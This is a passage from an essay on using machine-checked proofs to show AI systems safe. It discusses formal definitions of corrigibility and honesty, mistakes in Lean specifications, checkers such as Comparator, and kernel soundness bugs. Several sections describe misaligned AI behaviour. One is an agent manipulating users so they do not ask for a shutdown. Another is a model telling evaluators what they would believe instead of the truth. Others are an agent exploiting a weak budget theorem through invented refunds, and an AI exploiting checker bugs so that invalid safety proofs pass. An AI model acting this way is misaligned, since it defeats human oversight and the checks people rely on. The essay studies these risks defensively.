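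Löb's theorem, from 1955, poses a more serious problem for an AI that has to trust its successor's proofs. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can prove S itself. If S is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. Suppose an AI acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this for a given action only if T already proves that action safe, so it can't give a general proof that covers the successor's future decisions. The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. People can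 avoid the problem by keeping the checker outside the AI and making every successor submit a proof for each action. They then have to trust that the checker's logic is sound, as users of Lean already do.

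## Whether people can write the right statement and recognise it

A sound checker doesn't help anyone who gives it the wrong statement. Now that AI finds proofs so easily, the main dispute about proving AI safe is over whether people can write the right statement to prove. Optimists think people can write down enough of what they want from an AI system for a theorem about it to matter. Sceptics think nobody can write down the most important parts, or that anyone who tried would make mistakes without noticing.

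### What people can already write

How hard a safety statement is to write depends mostly on what somebody has to define first.

| Kind of statement | Example | What somebody has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | The agent deletes at most three files | The actions and the records they change |
| Limit on resources | The agent uses at most ten hours of processor time | A counter |
| Information flow | Nothing the agent publishes depends on a secret key | What an observer could see in two runs with different keys |
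| Physical effects | An overflow within three hours has a probability of at most 0.5% | A model of the reservoir |
| Corrigibility | The agent accepts correction and doesn't manipulate people to avoid it | What is good for those people, and what counts as manipulation |
| Honesty | The agent reports what it believes | What the agent believes |
| No harmful intent | The agent isn't trying to hurt anyone | What it means for a network to try to do something |

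Computers keep records of files, time and messages, so engineers can already write limits on actions, resources and information flow. They can also write limits on physical effects once they have a good enough model of those effects, but nobody has one for biology.

The other properties could each fall into one of three categories. A property is formally specifiable if people will someday write it in a form that a proof assistant can use. It is informally specifiable if they will find a precise definition but their tools can't work with it, perhaps only because the engineering would take too long. It is unspecifiable if nobody ever manages to write it down.

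For a large network, corrigibility and honesty can currently be specified only informally at best. Researchers have defined both mathematically, but nobody can work out whether a large network meets the definitions. They have also proposed definitions of intent, but these start from an agent's goals, which nobody can determine from a network's weights.

### A definition of corrigibility

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues informally described a corrigible agent. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken, and any agents it builds are corrigible too.

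Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned part of this into a formal definition. Let U measure how well things go for a person, with 0 as a neutral level, and let U₀ be what U would be if the agent shut down. The definition has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks the agent to shut down, it does, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever the expected value of U, given what they know, is below that of U₀.
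- **Caution:** the expected value of U₀ is at least 0, so the agent hasn't made itself too costly to turn off.

The theorem is that the expected value of U is then at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks for a shutdown and gets one, so the result is U₀. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected value of U is therefore at least that of U₀, which is at least 0.

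Suppose a conversation with a chatbot is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the user, and ending it is worth 0. A user who can tell which is which ends the bad conversations, so the average is 2. If the chatbot persuades the user that every conversation is good, the average falls to −1. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because the user is no longer vigilant.

The definition rules out manipulation only when it would stop a person from asking for a shutdown they need. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating somebody into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would still prefer to keep the agent running, so it meets the definition. The definition also leaves out intent, although Soares's version is about what the agent attempts. Vigilance also depends partly on the user, so a proof about software can't establish it.

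In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) writes the agent's goals directly and ranks them. From highest to lowest priority, they are to defer to the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises these goals in this order is corrigible in a simple one-step game, and extends the result to longer interactions in which the agent has learned each goal with a small error. Somebody would still have to show that a trained network has learned the goals that accurately, including in situations its training didn't cover.

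Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can leave people worse off on average, and that an agent can be beneficial without meeting the criteria for corrigibility. So even a perfect proof of corrigibility needs a further argument to support a claim of safety.

Researchers also disagree about the informal criteria. One popular version requires that the agent neither prevent people from pressing its shutdown button nor cause them to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to turn it off. Anyone writing a theorem about shutdown would have to decide whether to include that ban.

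### A definition of honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate honesty from truthfulness. Suppose somebody asks an agent for the value of Y, and it answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if, for every other possible value z,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z | what the agent observes)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An honest agent can therefore be wrong, as long as it gives its best guess.

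This definition allows some answers that most people would call misleading. An agent that gives a package a 51% chance of being harmless and a 49% chance of being a bomb counts as "honest" if it answers "harmless". A better definition could require the agent to report its probabilities, but two other assumptions would be harder to remove.

One assumption is that the agent and the people asking describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model. The other assumption is that the agent has definite beliefs for the definition to refer to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps people predict what the system does. That may be good enough for an experiment,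 but a theorem about a network would need an exact rule for deriving its beliefs from its weights.

Nayebi avoids referring to the agent's beliefs by rewarding it only if every statement it makes is true of the actual situation. Under that rule, an innocent mistake counts as a lie. An agent gets the full reward if it says nothing, because it has made no false statement, or if it misleads people by choosing which true things to mention.

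Friedl and colleagues also prove that feedback on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct during training. An agent that says what its evaluator would believe gives the same answers in training as an honest one, and differs only later, on questions where the evaluator would be wrong. Tests that the evaluator can mark correctly can't distinguish the two agents either.

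### How a statement goes wrong

Even a statement about familiar things is easy to get wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

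A mistake that makes the statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove it and the failed attempts would make people recheck it. A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

Suppose the office wants its purchasing program to record refunds, so somebody allows amounts to be negative by changing `Nat` to `Int`, the type of all whole numbers:

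```lean
def step (total amount : Int) : Int :=
  if total + amount ≤ 100 then total + amount else total

theorem within_budget (proposals : List Int) :
    proposals.foldl step 0 ≤ 100
```

The theorem is still true, and the old proof still works, because it never relied on amounts being positive. But an agent can now do this:

| Proposed amount | Stored total | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
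| −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| −100 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 |

The net total never exceeds 100, but the payments already add up to 300 and have no limit. The office has lost only 100 if the refunds are real, but everything it paid if the agent invented them.

To catch this, the theorem has to be about a different number, the sum of the positive amounts the program accepts. The claim that this sum stays within 100 is false for the new program, so nobody could have proved it. If the program also refuses negative amounts, the two numbers are equal and both claims are true. Lean can't check whether a theorem is about the number the office cares about.

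Other weak or wrong statements come from details of the language that are easy to overlook:

- **Types.** Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, consider a translation of "3/2 = 1.5" that doesn't specify the type of number. Lean assumes whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the AI ends up stating and proving that 3/2 = 1.
- **Order.** *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a highest point. With "there is" and "for every" swapped, it means only that for every point there is one at least as high, which is trivial because a point is as high as itself. Similarly, "one command stops the agent in every situation" is much more useful than "in every situation, some command stops the agent".
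- **Default values.** Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as 0. It also defines x/0 as 0, so a theorem that an agent's rate of accidents is below 1% holds automatically if the agent has never run.

People don't always notice when a formal statement is wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) showed three reviewers a Lean statement about matrices that was false because of the rule about inverses. The reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

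### Statements too long to read

Miranda argues that people can check the question while a machine checks the answer. The argument works best when the question is short, and Buzzard describes some on Xena that aren't. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. That code is needed just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib doesn't yet define everything the conjecture mentions.

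Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

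He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But most safety theorems lack this protection. For example, defining "harm" too narrowly makes it easier to prove that an agent does no harm.

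Sometimes the statement being checked isn't the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code, by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

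Software can reduce how much people have to read to check a theorem's statement. Yanahama and Sannai's tool finds every definition that could affect the theorem's meaning and leaves out whatever appears only in proofs. In one project on random motion, this cut the items to review for the main theorem from 227 to 14. The average reduction was 94–99% in three projects that were mostly proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project that was mostly definitions.

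Statements about AI systems will probably be more like those in the cryptography project, since somebody has to describe the system, its permissions and its surroundings. Written policies are also hard to formalise. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn US medical privacy rules into a formal language for access permissions. One permission can depend on several clauses, such as those on patients, their representatives and minors. Researchers have formalised fragments of such documents, but have not formalised a large one in full.

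### How often AI gets the statement wrong

If people find statements hard to write, AI could translate them from ordinary language, a task called autoformalisation. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well-formed and AI judges scored it at least 9 out of 10 for keeping the original meaning.

| System | Well-formed | Judged faithful |
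|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools, including Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the extra ones were unfaithful. After enough failed attempts, the model often wrote a statement that Lean accepted but that didn't mean what was intended. With error messages, 83% of the statements it finished in one or two steps were faithful, compared with only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

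The newer models are better than the table suggests. A closer review of the 54 translations that the judge rejected found only 4 real errors. In the other 50, either the judge had misread a correct translation or the textbook's statement was faulty or ambiguous. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, the models may have seen these textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Still, the error rate on textbook mathematics has clearly fallen substantially.

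This improvement creates a problem for whoever reviews the results. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones the judge misses, and f the share of correct ones it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If a check misses 10% of wrong statements and flags 10% of correct ones, 79% of the statements it flags are wrong when 30% of all statements are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% of all statements are wrong. In the second case, a reviewer gets eleven false alarms for every real error flagged and may stop paying attention, and in safety work that one error could be serious.

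Human translators are an imperfect standard for comparison. Min and colleagues report mistakes in 118 of the 371 problems (31.8%) in ProofNet, a benchmark that people wrote. For PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems, the figure was at least 8.6%. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some statements in another popular benchmark left out part of the problem or added helpful assumptions, and that models got full credit for proving these easier versions.

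Specifications for programs go wrong at least as often. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use an existing method to write verified programs for 164 simple coding problems, ten times each. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those accepted included any condition on the output, and only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the separate specification. For most of the others, Dafny proved little more than that the program was well-formed and would stop. The example in the model's prompt had no such condition either, so the model was following its instructions.

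Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that accepts a program only if it has a condition that refers to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Unless the tests or the tools were wrong, those programs' specifications didn't capture what the problems required.

An AI can write a worse specification when it is shown the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a description of a task and code for it. When the code was faulty, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the fault or that matched the faulty code. This supports Moon and Varshney's decision to hide the code from their model.

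### Checks for empty statements

A typical specification has the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(x, y)", where y is the program's output. If P is never true, every program meets the specification, including harmful ones. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an example. Its output condition Q got a perfect score because it accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but its input condition P accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle.

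Researchers use several checks to find vacuous or weak statements:

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look for an input that satisfies the assumptions | Assumptions that contradict each other | Assumptions that exclude only the dangerous inputs |
| Require the output condition to mention the specification | Missing conditions | A specification that is always true |
| Run the condition on correct and wrong outputs | Conditions that are too strict or too loose | Any kind of wrong output nobody thought of |
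| Put bugs in the program and see whether the proof fails | Theorems that any program would satisfy | Kinds of bug nobody tried |
| Translate the requirement twice and prove the results equivalent | Slips in one translation | Mistakes that both translations share |

Moon and Varshney ran automatic checks for vacuity and for conditions that didn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Google DeepMind put old bugs back into Signal's code. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) used altered programs to grade the conditions that AI models add to code. For one older open model, 89% of the conditions could run and 63% held on the correct program, but only 26% caught altered programs, so many of the true conditions were almost useless for detecting errors.

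In ordinary logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so an unrestricted prover could show that "1 + 1 = 2" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Checkers that test whether two translations are equivalent therefore limit the methods a proof may use. Min and colleagues cite one checker that is right 98% of the time when it reports a match but finds only 48% of the real matches.

Filters of this kind also don't show a reviewer where the mistake is. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) points out that most of them only decide whether to keep a statement, and tries to fix this by linking each part of the Lean text to the words it translates.

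Most of these checks would have passed the office's refund theorem, because its assumptions are consistent and many faulty programs violate it. A test would have exposed the problem if somebody had thought to try 100, −100, 100 and mark the result as unacceptable. That requires someone who can recognise bad behaviour. Almost anyone can do this for spending, but the dangerous cases for honesty are the ones where the evaluator can't tell that an answer is wrong.

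### Whether there is a theorem to find

Some researchers think these are ordinary difficulties that more work will overcome. In a 2021 online exchange, one alignment researcher argued for building a theory from assumptions about the world and people, such as the assumption that people are approximately rational. Once someone could state the theorem, they might get an AI to prove it. The researcher admitted that the theorem might be impossible to prove in practice, or that training an AI to prove it might be unsafe.

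A sceptic in the same exchange agreed that stating theorems about very capable AI seemed necessary but didn't think it was close to sufficient. The sceptic argued that it would be very hard to formalise realistic assumptions about biased people, and that a proof about a simplified model wouldn't give reliable guarantees about a large network.

The sceptic had also offered $1,000 for a much easier proof. Entrants had to take an image classifier that reads handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy, and find the largest change in its output when the last bit of one pixel changes. Somebody proposed setting the weights so that the first layer turns every pixel completely black or white, with the cutoff between brightness 127 and 128. Changing the last bit never moves a pixel across that cutoff, so the largest change is exactly 0. The sceptic was willing to pay if this worked, but said it had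 little to do with the safety proofs people care about. Even though an expert had written a short, precise challenge, an answer could satisfy it without serving its purpose.

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, predicted that AI would write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months. The author, an undergraduate, urged researchers to agree on formal definitions and prepare lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each, so that they wouldn't waste time when such a system arrived. When a reader asked to see the questions, the author replied that there weren't any yet, because Lean users hadn't formalised most of the necessary concepts, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity. The author started to define them and soon found the project was too big for one person.

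The proofs did arrive, though they took longer than a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the proof in Lean. AI can now write large libraries of definitions, such as the one Axiom's theorem uses, so a shortage of Lean code is a much smaller obstacle than it was for that student, but deciding which definitions are right is still a problem.

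Three days after the Riemann proof, Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof should make people more hopeful. Claude had worked through 175,000 Lean files and stayed trustworthy throughout. Snider thinks a similar system might make progress on understanding the billions of features inside a neural network before AI becomes too dangerous to use for such research.

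A commenter called Random Developer replied that this depends on whether there is anything to find. The commenter suspects that only weak alignment exists, and that it will fail the first time a superintelligence strongly wants it to. In the commenter's view, robust alignment might be considerably harder than proving that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, or might not exist at all. The commenter admits that this is an intuition rather than an argument.

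Both are discussing alignment research in general, not only theorems. For theorems, though, the comparison with mathematics favours the sceptic. The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, and P ≠ NP both have exact statements, so it is clear what a proof would have to prove. For alignment, an AI would also have to find the statement, and people would have to judge whether it was the right one.

Carey and Everitt have already proved a theorem, but there isn't yet one whose assumptions somebody can check for a real network and a real user, and whose conclusion excludes cases like the agent that cures cancer and manipulates people. AI could help by proposing definitions and then searching for behaviour that satisfies them but that people would reject. A definition that survived years of such searches would deserve some trust, much as cryptographers trust their definitions of security. The searches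 could still miss a kind of manipulation that people don't recognise as bad.

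## Whether to trust a proof that no person can follow

Even if the statement is right, the proof may be impossible for a person to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

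The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof a day after Alpöge released it. They hadn't read it either, but they had followed a checking procedure that would work just as well for a theorem about an AI system.

### Checking a stranger's proof

Suppose a stranger sends the office a Lean file with a proof of `within_budget`, the theorem that payments never exceed 100. The file compiles without errors. It could still be worthless, for instance because the stranger has changed a definition:

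```lean
def step (total amount : Nat) : Nat := 0
```

The theorem looks the same as before, but it's now about a program whose total is always 0. Or the stranger may have assumed the thing to be proved:

```lean
axiom trust_me (proposals : List Nat) :
    proposals.foldl step 0 ≤ 100
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one to a file. If someone adds an axiom called `trust_me` that states the theorem, the theorem's "proof" can be just a reference to `trust_me`. The file could also contain hidden hostile programs.

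Comparator, which the nonprofit behind Lean launched in June 2026, guards against all of these. The office writes a challenge file with its own definitions and theorem, and puts the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The stranger supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
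2. It does the same with the solution, so that programs hidden in the file can't reach anything important.
3. It compares the two exports. The theorem's statement, and every definition the statement depends on, must be identical. The changed `step` fails here.
4. It finds every axiom the proof relies on and rejects any that the office hasn't permitted. `trust_me` fails here.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the office wants, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

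Users normally permit Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object, and the third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection.

Extra axioms can be legitimate. In late November the company Axiom extended the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions, using three openly declared axioms that stand for published theorems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

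Comparator's guarantee requires a secure sandbox and at least one correct kernel. The office must also control the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the stranger's file beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge.

Comparator also can't evaluate a definition that the challenge leaves for the solver to fill in. In the documentation's example, a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope of getting "true" or "false", but the solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself. A badly phrased safety request would have the same problem. If people ask an AI for a number ε and a proof that the probability of harm is at most ε, the AI can correctly answer ε = 1, because no probability is greater than 1.

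### Who checked the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The two communities answered all four in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full.

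The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The hypothesis is that wherever the function is zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, the real part of the input is ½. The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, which Alpöge didn't write and which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.

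Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a separate rebuild on an offline machine produced an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

To check that the code proved the right theorem, the community wrote a new file that contained only the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement.

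Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, then published a record of what several checkers did with the proof. The times come from Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The reference version, in C++ | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | An independent kernel in Rust | Accepted the whole export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
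| con-leche | Has a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof | Accepted the whole export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | A kernel written in Lean itself | Accepted every file, after Sutherland raised a limit on computation for five of them |

The joint statement also lists con-ron, which has a correctness proof like con-leche's, and other checkers from outside contributors. According to ENTER.CO, two further runs with the official kernel had not finished on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland found that the five main theorems, including a generalised form of the hypothesis, use only the three standard axioms.

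Human refereeing had gone much worse for an earlier proof that relied on computers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees worked on it for four years and ended up "99% sure". Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which ran from 2003 to 2014. The Lean and Mathlib communities needed a day for the Riemann proof, and Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero.

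### Fermat's Last Theorem and the cost of checking

Anthropic had already released a Lean proof almost as long. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, more than five times the length of Mathlib. The argument was a simplified version of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so the mathematics wasn't new. Nobody tidied up the result, and about 7% of the non-boilerplate code is left over from early attempts that failed.

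The history of the theorem's human proof is a good argument for machine checking. Wiles first presented a proof in 1993. Two months later, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. AI-written papers have similar problems. Buzzard reports on Xena that three of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

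But a personal computer may not have enough memory to check a proof. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, and he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

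Buzzard checked Anthropic's proof on a computer that Anthropic provided. This hardly matters for a theorem that mathematicians have accepted since the 1990s, but it would matter a lot for a theorem about the safety of Anthropic's next model. Whoever controls the computer can control what appears on the screen, so a regulator would need its own hardware. Mathematicians already have a similar norm. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument.

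The effort needed to check a proof can also fall quickly. Five days after the Riemann proof came out, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five main theorems. Head Topics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives the length as 113,000 lines, including comments and blank lines. By either count, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary. A developer that wants outsiders to check a safety proof could be asked to shorten it first.

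### When the kernel is wrong

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug can make any statement provable. Suppose the checker accepts proofs of both P and "not P", and let Q be any statement, such as "this agent never causes harm". P implies "P or Q", and "not P" rules out P, so Q follows.

Lean had two such faults in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and according to the release notes (Lean 2026), such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps untrusted programs away from the kernel, so this fault didn't affect it.

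The other fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you always get to 1. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, which had no `sorry` in it, even though the proof was invalid.

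In some cases, the kernel skipped a required check on nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. The dates come from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

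This fault was in the kernel's own reasoning, so a sandbox gave no protection. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a bad proof could also get past Comparator. Nanoda didn't have the same fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the fault in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda, which somebody else had reported and had only just been fixed. If someone ran both kernels with a slightly old copy of nanoda, both could have accepted a bad proof.

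Similar problems have turned up several times. Early in 2026, people using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes the kernel written in Lean and a partial proof of its correctness, reports that the work exposed a soundness bug. Another set of Lean release notes lists several soundness fixes, some for faults that affected Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

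AI's ability to find these faults helps developers fix them, but it also means that an AI asked to prove a safety theorem may be able to find one that nobody has reported. The AI could exploit it without plotting anything, because if training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, exploiting a fault earns the same reward as proving the theorem. Buzzard mentions this as one reason some people give for thinking that Lean verification "doesn't tell us much at all", though he doesn't agree with them.

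A soundness bug does limited damage to a theorem that people store and reuse. Once somebody finds the fault, everyone can rerun the old proofs through the repaired kernel, and the bad ones fail. The bug does more damage in a gatekeeper that approves an AI's actions one at a time. If the gatekeeper approved an irreversible action before the repair, rerunning the proof only shows what went wrong. The July repair took one hour from the time the bug was reported, but Kumar's file had already been public for three days, and the fault was older.

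### What a second kernel adds

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it have unnoticed bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

This argument is strong for accidental errors. As with the two conditions that made the coding agent wipe a folder, a joint failure is very unlikely if the kernels' faults are independent. A weak correlation between the faults can make it much more likely, though two kernels are still safer than one.

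Multiplying small probabilities is no use against an AI that searches for faults on purpose. If the AI takes a week to find a usable fault in one kernel, it might take two weeks to find one in each of two kernels. It also has to build one proof that exploits both faults. That is usually harder, since a proof that relies on a fault in one kernel normally fails in the other, but Kumar's example shows that it can be done. Each extra kernel therefore adds to the attacker's work rather than multiplying it. Both faults must also be unrepaired at the same time, so updating the kernels promptly helps a lot.

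Independent kernels may also share faults. A programmer who writes a new kernel by following the official one can copy its mistakes. Checkers that read the same export file all depend on the program that produced it, and checkers that run on the same computer all depend on that computer. If AI models write most of the kernels, they may make the same errors in all of them. If the logic itself were inconsistent, every correct kernel would accept a proof of a contradiction.

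To encourage competition, Lean's developers have run a public arena since April 2026 where anyone can submit a kernel. According to slides from Lean, disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would have revealed alone. Finding these bugs requires a proof on which the kernels disagree, so people who deliberately build bad proofs are doing useful work.

Con-leche and con-ron deal with the worry about the logic more directly, because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent, which hardly anyone doubts. It also needs the same bridging assumptions as any other proof about a program, such as that the processor does what its makers intend, and something had to check it.

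None of this gives much reason to doubt the Riemann proof. Anyone who had found a soundness bug could have "proved" the hypothesis in a short file, as Gopinathan's reduction of the Collatz disproof shows, and would not have needed 175,187 files of number theory. An accidental exploit somewhere in those files would be harder to notice, but it would have had to get past every checker and remain after more than 99% of the code was removed.

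A proof about a dangerous AI may not have these advantages. The theorem may be one nobody expected to be true, and the author may be a system with a reason to cheat. It then makes sense to require a short proof, several up-to-date kernels from different authors, and at least one kernel with its own correctness proof, all of which Lean already offers.

### The objection that a proof must be understood

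ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said no human understood it yet. Some mathematicians are angry about that. Brian Conrad of Stanford said it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

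In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) turn the complaint into an argument about what a proof is. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share those ideas, discuss them and build on them. Such a proof also gives people a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through it themselves. De Toffoli and Duede admit that the proofs mathematicians write are full of gaps and small mistakes, which the community finds over time.

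Mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the new ideas it should contain. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that somebody who spends months on a proof also learns which approaches fail, and which steps are essential and which are routine. Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra", and a Lean file doesn't include it.

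The objection that no person can follow the proof is much weaker as a reason to doubt the theorem. Very few people could go through Wiles's proof, so most mathematicians have always taken Fermat's Last Theorem on somebody's word. With a Lean proof, anyone with a big enough computer can run the check, and a determined amateur can write the kernel that does the checking. This also gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on its author, although the reason comes from examining the checker instead of the ideas.

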